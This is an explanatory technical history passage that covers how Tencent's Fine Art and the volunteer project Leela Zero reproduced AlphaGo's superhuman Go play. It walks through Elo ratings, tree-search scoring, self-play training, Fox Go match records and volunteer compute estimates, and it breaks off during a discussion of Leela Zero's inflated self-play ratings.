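# How other groups reproduced superhuman Go after AlphaGo: Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

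## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2018, and what the followers set out to reproduce

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google owns. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Within about three years, several other groups had Go programs of superhuman or near-superhuman strength. The Chinese company Tencent built Fine Art. Leela Zero trained on volunteers' computers. Facebook's AI researchers built ELF OpenGo, and David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that training KataGo took about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook had used. Tencent kept Fine Art private, while the other projects published their code and trained networks.

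Most of these groups documented their work, so the episode gives unusually good evidence of how long a technical lead lasts and how much less a breakthrough might have cost. Interpreting the evidence requires some knowledge of Go and of the method DeepMind described.

### The game and the measurement of strength

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty intersections next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and under Chinese rules each side then scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. Because White moves second, it gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties.

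*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that these few rules allow about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves. Chess programs handle their smaller tree by scoring positions with rules that experts write by hand. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found handwritten rules that worked well for Go. Until 2015, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

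Programs and people both carry Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected share of wins:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Here R_a and R_b are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means about 76 percent of games, and a lead of 400 about 91 percent. DeepMind's tournament treated 230 points, or 79 percent, as roughly one amateur rank. (The 2016 paper prints the formula with the exponential function, but its 79 percent only comes out with base 10.)

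An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it, and ratings from a program's games against its own earlier versions are especially unreliable. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *ELF OpenGo* that such a rating rises whenever the newest network beats its predecessor, however it would do against older versions, and that comparing more intermediate versions raises the rating further.

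Handicap stones, which the weaker side places on the board before play starts, give another measure of the gap. AlphaGo gave four stones to Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs of 2015, and still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. By DeepMind's estimate, the four stones were worth about 600 rating points to Crazy Stone and 525 to Zen. DeepMind left the komi in place, so four stones amounted to three free moves, each worth about 175 to 200 rating points.

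None of this compares a program with the best humans. A program is superhuman if it consistently beats the best professionals in even games (those without handicap). The relevant evidence for each program is therefore who its opponents were, how many games they played, how much time they had and what hardware the program ran on.

### How a network guides the search

The strongest programs before AlphaGo already used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program builds a tree of possible moves from the current position. To judge a new position, it plays fast, partly random moves to the end of the game and records who won. DeepMind added two neural networks that take the board as input. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. The value network estimates who will win, so the search need not play to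 the end of the game. From AlphaGo Zero (2017) onwards, one network with two outputs did both jobs.

One step of the search is a playout. (Papers also call it a simulation, a visit or a rollout.) In the later programs it runs like this:

1. The program starts at the current position and walks down the tree it has built so far, at each position taking the move with the highest score.
2. When the walk arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain, the program adds it.
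3. The network evaluates the new position once, which yields probabilities for the next moves and an estimate of the result.
4. The program carries that estimate back up the path, adding one to the visit count of each move on it and updating each move's average value.

After a set number of playouts, or when time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. DeepMind preferred this to playing the move with the highest average evaluation because a single outlier affects the visit count less.

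Everything turns on the score in the first step. Wu defines it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\text{score}(m) = V(m) + c_{\text{PUCT}} \times P(m) \times \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + N(m)}$$

where m is a candidate move. V(m) is the average value of the positions that the search has examined below that move, from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. P(m) is the probability that the policy output gave the move before any search. N(m) counts the playouts that have gone through the move, and T is the total for all the candidates together. The constant c_PUCT sets how much weight the second term gets. That second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the visits pile up, and then the average value decides.

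To illustrate how the two terms trade off, suppose a position has three legal moves after 100 playouts and c_PUCT is 1.5, the value Facebook's team used.

| Move | P | N | V | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| B | 0.35 | 20 | −0.02 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| C | 0.15 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.073 | 0.253 |

The bonus for C is 1.5 × 0.15 × 10 ÷ 31, or 0.073. The network gave this move a low probability, but the search has found good positions after it, and C gets the next playout by a narrow margin. If that playout reaches a bad position, with a value of −0.20, C's average drops to 0.168 and its score to 0.238. A then leads with 0.248 and gets the following playout.

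The original AlphaGo also evaluated each new position with both its value network and a fast game played out to the end, and averaged the two results. This version won at least 95 percent of games against versions that used only one of the two methods. AlphaGo Zero dropped the fast games and relied on the network alone.

### How self-play trains the network

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo partly on human games. The policy network learned to predict a human player's next move from 28.4 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. It was right 57 percent of the time, up from the previous record of 44 percent. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favor the moves that won.

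The value network was harder to train. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so when DeepMind trained on whole human games, the network memorised them. Its error was 0.19 on positions from the training set and 0.37 on positions it had not seen. To fix this, DeepMind had the program play some 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on unseen positions.

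AlphaGo Zero replaced all of these stages with a single loop and used no human games. It starts from a network with random weights. The program plays itself, running a full tree search for every move. For each position, it saves the board, the share of playouts that each move received, and the game's final result. Training then moves the network's policy output closer to the search's shares and its value output closer to the result. A network with search plays better than the network alone, so training on the search's results improves the network, which in turn makes the next searches better.

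Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. In the second, **π** contains each move's share of the search, and **p** contains the network's probability for each move. The last term discourages large weights θ, and its constant c is unrelated to the one in the selection formula.

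Suppose the search in the example had stopped at 100 playouts. Its shares would be 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, compared with the network's 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, so training would raise the probability of C and lower that of B. The second term would be 1.13, and its minimum would be 1.03, reached when the network matches the search exactly. If the player to move won and the network had predicted 0.10, the first term would add (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. Each game provides a new policy target at every move but only one result, which may depend more on a blunder fifty moves later than on the current position.

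The training loop could keep reinforcing the network's existing preferences, because a move with a tiny probability gets no playouts and so never appears in the targets. To counter this, the program mixed random noise into the probabilities at the first step of each search, so that it sometimes explored moves the network considered very unlikely.

Tian and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero was trained. Many self-play workers play games at 1,600 playouts per move and add them to a buffer that holds the latest 500,000 games. A training worker draws random positions from the buffer, and after every 1,000 batches it sends a candidate network to an evaluator. The candidate takes over self-play only if it wins at least 55 percent of 400 games against the current network. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and always played with the newest weights. It also halved the playouts to 800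 per move and stopped multiplying the data by rotating and reflecting the board, a trick particular to Go.

### DeepMind's results

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a second-dan professional (a low professional rank), 5–0 in a formal match held privately at DeepMind's London office. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It also played five informal games against Fan Hui at a faster pace and lost two of them. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest humans, but a match against a second-dan player was not enough evidence for that.

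The first paper, published in *Nature* on 27 January 2016, made the method public six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol that made it famous. Hassabis (2016) named Lee as the next opponent the same day in *AlphaGo*, the company's announcement of the result.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. This was far stronger evidence of AlphaGo's strength, though it was still five games against one man. If two players were equally strong, a given player would win 4–1 or better about 19 percent of the time.

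The next version removed that doubt. Around New Year 2017, an account named "Master" won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss, and DeepMind then revealed that it was AlphaGo. In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's number one, at a summit in Wuzhen, China. It won all three games, which DeepMind's *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* had described as the centrepiece of the event. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, so later programs could not play against it.

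The AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October 2017. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, the new program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol after three days of self-play, and after 40 days it was stronger than Master. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AlphaGo Zero played no public match against a professional, so the case for calling it superhuman rests on its wins over older versions, and the margins are large enough to make that inference safe.

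AlphaZero, in December 2017, applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go it beat the smaller AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for three days, by 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day run for AlphaZero. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*, with a similar result of 61 percent. Training for Go took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the *Science* article, with 700,000 training steps in both. Both used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and Wu counts about 41 TPU-years for the run.

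### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The 2016 paper describes the network layer by layer and gives the 48 planes of input features, the source and size of the human data, the hardware, and a table of search constants, including a c_PUCT of 5. A group with human game records and a few dozen graphics processors had most of what it needed to start reproducing AlphaGo.

The AlphaGo Zero paper removed the need to collect human games, and DeepMind offered AlphaGo Zero's own games for download. But Tian and colleagues, who tried to follow the later papers closely, found no value for c_PUCT in either the AlphaGo Zero or the AlphaZero paper, and none for the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that keeps parallel threads from all reading the same line. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give the number of self-play workers, which they took to be the part that used the most compute, so outsiders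 could not work out the total. The AlphaZero paper gives the number of workers but omits the size of the game buffer. The *Science* version of the AlphaZero paper included pseudocode in its supplement, but by then Leela Zero had been training for a year.

DeepMind never released the working code or the trained networks. In the paper reporting their own reproduction, Tian and colleagues wrote that this and the need for thousands of TPUs made the approach "very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce".

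They and the others had a fairly specific target. The three-day AlphaGo Zero used a network of 20 residual blocks (the repeated groups of layers in the network's trunk) with 256 channels each, and ELF OpenGo and KataGo both used that size for their main runs. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero had 40 blocks. Facebook's team had to choose the missing settings itself. It used a c_PUCT of 1.5, a virtual loss of 1.0, and AlphaGo Zero's buffer of 500,000 games, since the AlphaZero paper did not give a buffer size.

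## Fine Art, Tencent's program, 2016 to 2018

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, started its own Go project on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's first paper appeared in *Nature*. It had an advantage over most other followers because it owned Fox Go, one of China's largest Go servers, where many professionals played. By the spring of 2017 its program Fine Art (*Jueyi* in Chinese) was beating most of these professionals. Tencent kept the code and the networks private, so public information about how the program works comes from interviews and press statements. The fullest source is a March 2017 interview with the team's leader, Liu Yongsheng, by the technology news site Synced.

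### From an internal message to the UEC Cup

The project began with a message from Yao Xing, a Tencent vice president, who asked Liu if he felt confident about building a Go program and suggested starting with chess if he did not. Liu knew little about the subject and asked for time. He read about Go and Go programs over the Chinese New Year holiday. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted to do more research, but he promised a demonstration within a month. It was ready on 4 March, five days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, and it played at about 5 kyu, the level of an intermediate amateur. (Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9.)

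Tencent made the project official at the end of March and gave it a team that came to 13 people. Half worked on the algorithm and half on applying it, and some members knew nothing about Go. By the end of June the program had passed amateur 6 dan, about ten ranks above the version in the demonstration.

In August Tencent put the program on Fox Go under a pseudonym, and on 23 August it beat a professional for the first time. On 4 September, under another name, it won eight games in a row against the professional Ko Reibun. It began playing as Fine Art on 1 November and beat Jiang Weijie, a world champion, the next day. On 19 November it won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, and on 28 November it won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player.

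Fine Art's first tournament was the Computer Go UEC Cup, an annual event for programs at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, held on 18 and 19 March 2017. DeepMind declined an invitation. Fine Art won all 11 of its games in a field of 30, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017). It beat the runner-up, the Japanese program DeepZenGo, twice. Liu thought both games were level for the first 100 moves and that Fine Art won them in the middle game and endgame. A week later, Fine Art beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan Japanese professional, in an even game.

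### The recipe and Tencent's additions

Liu told Synced that Fine Art "more or less follows" the AlphaGo of the 2016 paper. Both used a policy network trained on human games, a value network, self-play and Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind's results gave the team good reason to expect gains from self-play. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) notes that AlphaGo won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program, after its policy network had been trained through self-play. Liu gave the interview seven months before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, so it doesn't show how the 2018 versions of Fine Art worked. They may have used the newer method.

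Liu claimed two improvements on the paper. One was a more accurate value network, which he credited for Fine Art's judgment of the whole board. The other was a set of methods for producing better training games through self-play. As an example of the benefit, he said that Fine Art handled capturing races much better than many other programs. In these races, two neighbouring groups of opposite colors cannot both survive, and the side that first fills the last empty intersections around the other group wins, so one miscounted move can decide the game.

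Improving the value network made sense, since it had given DeepMind the most trouble in training. But Liu did not explain how either improvement worked. Tencent published no ablation, a training run with one component removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the improvements helped.

Tencent's publicity emphasized the help of professional players. When the interviewer asked how they fitted into a system that learns by itself, and whether the team had written human rules into the program, Liu said that it made its decisions without human intervention. The professionals' job was to find faults, because once ordinary players could no longer beat Fine Art, the team could not easily measure its strength or see what was wrong with it. Top players went through its games with the team, looking for mistakes, their causes and possible remedies. Tencent also brought in Luo Xihe, a 9-dan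 professional, as a training partner, and professionals on Fox Go played hundreds more test games.

Liu gave no hardware figures. He said Fine Art had a centralized version and a distributed one, that the two were not far apart, and that the distributed version used fewer resources than DeepMind had published for AlphaGo. AlphaGo used so much hardware against Fan Hui that this comparison gives only a loose upper limit on what Fine Art needed to play a game, and no limit on what it needed for training. Tencent's cloud-computing service generated the training data, at a cost the company did not disclose.

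Yao and Liu both promised academic papers describing the innovations and giving details of the dataset. No such paper seems to have appeared, although one in Chinese might have gone unnoticed abroad. Other groups could therefore learn from Fine Art that DeepMind's method worked for another team, but very little about how to reproduce it with fewer resources.

### The record on Fox Go

Most of the evidence for Fine Art's strength comes from its games on Fox Go, for which press reports give two different totals. Synced reported 406 wins in 534 games up to 9 March 2017. China Daily reported 388 wins in 509 games up to the same day, so extra days of play cannot account for the 25 additional games. A timeline based on Tencent's news site, which a member posted in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, also gives 388 wins and 121 losses, even though it runs to 18 March. One count may have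 included games under pseudonyms that the other left out, but none of the reports explains the difference. Both totals give a win rate of 76 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points over the average opponent.

That average covers months in which the program was changing quickly. Quartz reported that Fine Art won ten games in a row against Ke Jie after an update in February 2017, and China Daily put its overall score against him at 16 wins in 21 games. According to Synced, its win rate against national and world champions settled at around 90 percent after 14 February. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, which is a better estimate than the average of the program's strength by the time of the UEC Cup.

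Fine Art was probably still weaker than the AlphaGo version that had played online as Master. Power (2017), in *The Power Report*, drew that conclusion from Fine Art's overall win rate, and it holds for the higher rate too. A player who wins 90 percent of games would win 60 in a row about once in 560 attempts, and Master had won 60 in a row against similar opponents. But by February or March 2017, about thirteen months after Yao's message, Fine Art was consistently beating the best professionals in even games, at least online.

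Quick online games are a weaker test than a formal match. A program can examine thousands of positions in a few seconds, while a professional who has to move quickly relies on intuition and overlooks things, so speed can exaggerate the program's lead. Speed does not always help the program, though, and Fan Hui's only wins against AlphaGo came in fast games. Professionals also have little at stake on a server, and may try unusual openings or play when tired. Tencent itself ran the server, decided when to put up new versions and supplied the totals. A series of long games for prize money against someone like Ke Jie would have been a stronger test, but Tencent does not seem to have arranged one.

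### Handicap games

Games without a handicap are a poor measure of a large gap in strength. According to an unsourced post in the forum thread *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* (2017), a late-2017 version of Fine Art won 99 of 100 games on Fox Go. If that is right, more such games would have shown little except that the program was far ahead. Handicap stones bring the win rate closer to 50 percent, which makes the size of the gap easier to estimate.

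Until 2016, programs needed handicap stones against professionals. Most of the games in this table are exhibition games that professionals played against the leading programs after each UEC Cup. They are listed in a game archive at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science. DarkForest was an earlier Facebook program.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Winner |
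|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | Program received 4 | Program |
| March 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto | Program received 4 | Professional |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | Program received 4 | Program |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | Program received 3 | Professional |
| March 2016 | DarkForest | Kobayashi Koichi | Program received 3 | Professional |
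| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi | Program received 3 | Program |
| March 2017 | Fine Art | Ichiriki Ryo | None | Program |
| January 2018 | Fine Art | Ke Jie | Program gave 2 | Program |
| November 2018 | Fine Art | Li Qincheng | Program gave 2 | Professional |

Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves on Fox Go on 17 January 2018. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, Ke conceded that the program was as strong as he was even with that handicap. Tencent had upgraded Fine Art on 10 January, and the program had since won 30 of its 34 games against professionals, giving two stones in each.

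The size of a two-stone handicap depends on komi. It is one move if White keeps the komi, and about a move and a half if White gives it up, as is customary. The federation's report does not give the komi for the January games. Either way, Fine Art won 88 percent of its games from behind and would have won more from an even start, so these results are good evidence that it was superhuman by January 2018. However, the games were played on the same server, and the caveats about quick games apply again.

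Handicap games are also hard for these programs because a network trained on even games between equal players estimates the chance of winning against an opponent as good as itself. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, reported that at the start of a two-stone game with 7.5 komi, Facebook's public ELF network gave White a 0.4 percent chance of winning and a public Leela Zero network gave 12 percent. When the estimate is as low as ELF's, almost every move looks equally lost, so the average values barely distinguish good moves from bad ones and the search relies on the policy network's move preferences, learned from even games. A human teacher who gives stones complicates the position and waits for the weaker player to slip, but an ordinary program does not look for moves that are hard for its particular opponent. It may also resign at once if its estimate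 starts below the threshold for resigning. Developers can reduce the problem by changing the komi that the program assumes. Uberdude guessed from the way Fine Art resigned on Fox Go that Tencent had added some special handling.

The loss to Li Qincheng, a 9-dan professional, shows how this can matter. Li beat Ke Jie in the final of Tencent's own tournament on 20 November 2018 and played Fine Art with two stones the next day. Forum members believed each side had two hours and Black gave the normal komi, which would make the handicap only one move, but they were not certain of the komi. Li won a large, messy fight. Uberdude thought the fight suited Li because its aim was clear and the sequences were short enough for a human to calculate, which gave the program little chance to catch up gradually through better judgment. He added that a top professional playing for serious money is a harder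 opponent than the average professional on Fox Go, but he cautioned against reading much into one game. A program that wins 30 of 34 such games still loses about one in eight or nine.

### DeepZenGo and Golaxy

Fine Art was one of several private programs that followed the 2016 paper. Another, DeepZenGo, grew out of Zen, a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima that had won the UEC Cup three times with older methods. Its backers announced the project on 1 March 2016 with a slogan about surpassing AlphaGo, according to an interview with the computer-game researcher Wu Ren, *吴韧：计算机围棋是人工智能技术的充分体现* (2016). In November 2016 DeepZenGo lost an even match to Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, by two games to one. In March 2017 it beat Iyama Yuta but lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting, so it was near the top professionals but not reliably ahead of them. Uberdude later recalled in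 *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017* that people had blamed its trouble in the March event on a value network trained for Chinese scoring, while the tournament used Japanese rules. That August DeepZenGo beat Fine Art, which it had lost to earlier, in the semi-final of the World AI Go Open in China and went on to win the title, according to the forum thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*. CGI, a Taiwanese program, had also beaten Fine Art in the preliminary rounds. In December Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in 248 moves in the final of the AI Ryusei tournament in Tokyo, which Power also covered. Results like these compare whole systems, because the organisers did not equalise the hardware. DeepZenGo ran on one server with four graphics processors at the UEC Cup, while the AI Ryusei rules, in Igo & Shogi Channel's *Requirements*, set no limit on the computer and let teams connect to a remote one.

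Beijing Thinker Technology's program Golaxy appeared in April 2018. By its developers' account in Igo & Shogi Channel's *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, it first played 30 games against professionals and won 28, always playing White without komi, a handicap of about half a move. On 27 April it beat Ke Jie in an even game in Fuzhou, and it won 40 of its next 41 games against professionals. China Daily's *Ke Jie defeated by domestic AI Go program* (2018) called this Ke's second loss to a program in an open contest, after AlphaGo, which leaves out his many losses to Fine Art on Fox Go. Jin Xing, Golaxy's chairman, told Gao, in *Chinese AI Go program wins faceoff with top player Ke Jie*, that his team had learned from AlphaGo's paper and then changed the input features, the model and the algorithm. The team also made the program aim for points as well as for a win. A program that maximises only its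 chance of winning gives away points when it is ahead, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by twenty. In July Golaxy came second in a Tencent tournament whose entrants, according to Yamashita (2018), in *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June*, included Fine Art, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In August it won the second World AI Go Open. Jin said that Golaxy could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games, but like Tencent he gave no figures to support this.

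## Leela Zero, trained on volunteers' computers from 2017

The companies behind Fine Art and Golaxy kept their code and costs private. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in public with Leela Zero, a program trained on volunteers' home computers. He barely played Go himself, but he had already written a chess program, Sjeng, and a Go program, Leela, which learned from the games of strong human players.

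### The estimate of 1,700 years

On 20 October 2017, days after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Pascutto wrote to a mailing list for Go programmers. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, reported that he had rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, one of the best graphics cards then sold to consumers. He reasoned like this:

1. The card evaluated 2,000 batches of eight positions in 93 seconds, or about 172 positions a second.
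2. At AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts, one move would therefore take 9.3 seconds. DeepMind reported 0.4 seconds.
3. At a guess of 200 moves per game, one game would take 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes.
4. DeepMind's 40-day run had produced 29 million games.

$$\frac{9.3 \times 200 \times 29{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds}}{31{,}557{,}600 \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ years}$$

Pascutto had first guessed seven years, the total computing time of 64 graphics processors running for 40 days. But those processors only trained the network, and other machines played the games. Even at 0.4 seconds a move, 29 million games would take about 73 years on one machine, so DeepMind must have had about 670 machines playing at once to finish in 40 days. Pascutto asked the list to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. Another member replied that, according to a Reddit post, DeepMind had used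 thousands of TPUs, and Pascutto agreed that this made much more sense.

He wanted to share the work among volunteers. Judging by the number of people who lent computers to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, he expected about 10 to join, or 80 with a lot of luck. The work would still take about 170 years with 10 volunteers, or 20 years with 80.

### Ways to shorten it

People on the list found most of the ways to reduce the computation that same evening. Álvaro Begué suggested a network of 20 blocks with 128 channels, which he estimated would need about an eighth of the computation. Halving the blocks halves the work, and halving the channels cuts it to a quarter because each layer connects every input channel to every output channel. Pascutto added that 400 playouts per move would probably be enough, which would cut the work by another factor of four. If the run still needed 29 million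 games, these reductions would combine as follows.

| Set-up | Total saving | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40x256 network, 1,600 playouts, one card | 1 | 1,700 years |
| 20x128 network | 8 | 210 years |
| 20x128 network, 400 playouts | 32 | 53 years |
| The same with 10 volunteers | 320 | 5 years |
| The same with 80 volunteers | 2,560 | 8 months |

Pascutto also hoped to need fewer games, since a smaller network should learn faster, and he thought ten people could get some results in a few months. But the smaller network would end up weaker. In DeepMind's paper, the 20-block network stopped at around 4,300 Elo and the 40-block network reached 5,180, and Pascutto was proposing a network smaller than either.

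His solution was to keep every game. A saved game holds the positions, the moves and the result, none of which depends on the size of the network that played it. When a small network stops improving, developers can therefore train a larger one on the old games and continue from there. Starting small wastes little work, and developers need the slower evaluations of a large network only at the end.

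Other members suggested starting on a 9 by 9 board, where games are short, or with human games. One member, who sold a Go program, planned to start with human games and said he would be content with a strong amateur level after six months on two graphics processors. Pascutto didn't want to use human games, and later explained that he left out human knowledge so that players could see where the program's choices agreed with those of the best humans.

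### What the volunteers' machines did

Volunteers could help because almost all the work was playing games. Pascutto measured that his graphics card could train on 128 positions a second. The card would take about four and a half hours to process the 1,000 batches of 2,048 positions used to train each AlphaGo Zero candidate, and eight and a half days to play each candidate's 400 test games.

Playing games also works well over slow home connections. Once a machine has the current network, it can play a whole game without contacting anyone. A game takes many minutes to compute but produces only about a megabyte of training data before compression, based on the file format on Leela Zero's project page, which uses a few kilobytes of text per position. No game depends on any other, so it does no harm if one machine is ten times slower than another or drops out.

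Training is different, because every step changes the weights that the next step starts from. If several machines shared a batch, each would have to send the others its proposed corrections to all the weights before any of them could start the next step. A 40x256 network has about 47 million weights, or 190 megabytes of corrections. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would need two and a half minutes to send them, while Pascutto's single card could process the whole batch in 16 seconds. So the project trained its networks centrally, on the pooled games.

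According to the documentation in Leela Zero's *leela-zero-server*, each volunteer ran a small program called AutoGTP, which requested a task from the server. The server assigned either a self-play game or a match between two networks, and sent the settings. AutoGTP fetched the network, played the game, uploaded the game record and training data, and requested the next task. The server stored each game in a database with the identity of the network that played it, the software version, the settings and the random seed. Someone with the server's password submitted each newly trained network.

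Volunteers did not need an account. The server sent a verification code with each task, to be returned with the game, and signed the settings of match games. These checks tied a result to a task the server had handed out, but they could not prove that the volunteer's machine had played the game properly. A faulty graphics card or a modified program could still have sent bad data. SAI, a later volunteer project, required people to register so that it could trace and contact anyone who uploaded wrong data.

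Leela Zero kept AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent threshold for promoting a new network, equivalent to a lead of 35 Elo points. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, the server promoted a candidate once there was 95 percent confidence that it met the threshold. Instead of always playing 400 games, Pascutto used a sequential test, which checks after each game how well the results so far fit each hypothesis and stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other. If the hypotheses are win rates of 50 and 55 percent, the test rejects a candidate that loses its first 28 games, and a candidate that truly wins 60 percent needs about 200 games on average to pass. Most candidates in such a run fail, so stopping early saved the volunteers' computers a lot of time.

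The project otherwise copied AlphaGo Zero closely, with one correction. DeepMind's network received a plane of ones when Black was to move and zeros when White was. Convolutional layers fill the area beyond the board with zeros, so the edge stood out only when Black was to move. Leela Zero removed this difference by using two planes, one for each color. It did not reduce playouts to the 400 per move that Pascutto had suggested. The project's own answer gives 3,200 per move in self-play, twice AlphaGo Zero's number, while a forum post from early 2018 gives 1,600.

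### The run from November 2017

Pascutto released the first version of the program on 25 October 2017, five days after his message, and the public run began on 10 November. Its first network had one block and eight channels.

Early games looked absurd to Go players. The program knew the rules but no tactics, and it filled in the empty points that kept its own stones alive. The scoring counted every stone still on the board, so the program had to learn to capture dead stones that human players would agree to remove. Some games ended after two moves because the random noise in self-play occasionally made Black pass on the first turn, and White could then pass too and win on komi.

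Forum members followed the project from outside in the thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017). Version 0.6 in November ran faster and fixed two bugs, one that weakened the program in the endgame and another that could freeze it when few legal moves remained. At that time, 288 machines were producing 2,383 games an hour, or about one game every seven minutes per machine. One member calculated that reproducing AlphaGo Zero would take 150 days at 200,000 games a day. Another estimated that doing this on rented Amazon machines would cost roughly 1.2 million dollars.

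The volunteers never came near 200,000 games a day. By early May 2018 the project had about 7 million games, according to Uberdude in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, an average of about 40,000 a day since the start. That was more than the roughly 5 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but much smaller networks had played most of Leela Zero's games.

In the European Go Federation's May 2018 interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto*, Pascutto said he had expected about 10 volunteers and generally had over 500. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reported about 500 people connecting each day, and never fewer than 200 at once. Pascutto told the newspaper that each of AlphaZero's 5,000 chips was about as powerful as four high-end graphics cards, and that his project was probably several hundred times slower than AlphaZero.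 This implies that Leela Zero had the equivalent of under a hundred high-end cards running around the clock, which is plausible for several hundred people running ordinary cards part of the time.

The plan to start small and grow worked. The last column of this table is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that the compute per evaluation is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels.

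| Date | Network size | Cost per evaluation, against 40x256 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2018 | 5x64 | 1/128 |
| Later in January 2018 | 6x128 | 1/27 |
| During 2018 | 10x128 | 1/16 |
| During 2018 | 15x192 | 1/5 |
| During 2018 | 20x256 | 1/2 |
| By 24 December 2018 | 40x256 | 1 |

Leela Zero improved unevenly. The thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) opened at the start of January with a complaint that the program had stopped improving, but a network about 200 Elo points stronger appeared almost at once. Later that month, the thread recorded large gains after the move to a 6x128 network and a bug fix a few days later.

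AlphaGo Zero's rule for testing new networks was not designed for Leela Zero's moves to larger ones. It gave both networks the same number of visits in match games, so a network that took twice as long to evaluate got twice the computing time and could pass without being any stronger with equal time. Pascutto therefore decided on the changes of size by hand. According to the forum thread *Leela Zero*, he held back a 20x256 network that was much stronger per visit than the 10x128 one, because it was no stronger in equal time, and moved to 15x192 first. When the project did move to 20x256, the older 15x192 network still won six games to four in a user's small test at five minutes a side, reported in *LZ's progression*. Ten games are too few to settle which was stronger, but the result fits the expectation that a larger network has to train for a while before its better evaluations make up for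 its slower search.

### Ratings that ran away, and games from ELF

Leela Zero's Elo chart was based on self-play, with random play set at zero, and it greatly overstated the program's strength. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut noted that the chart had reached 12,000, while AlphaGo Master's published rating was about 4,700.

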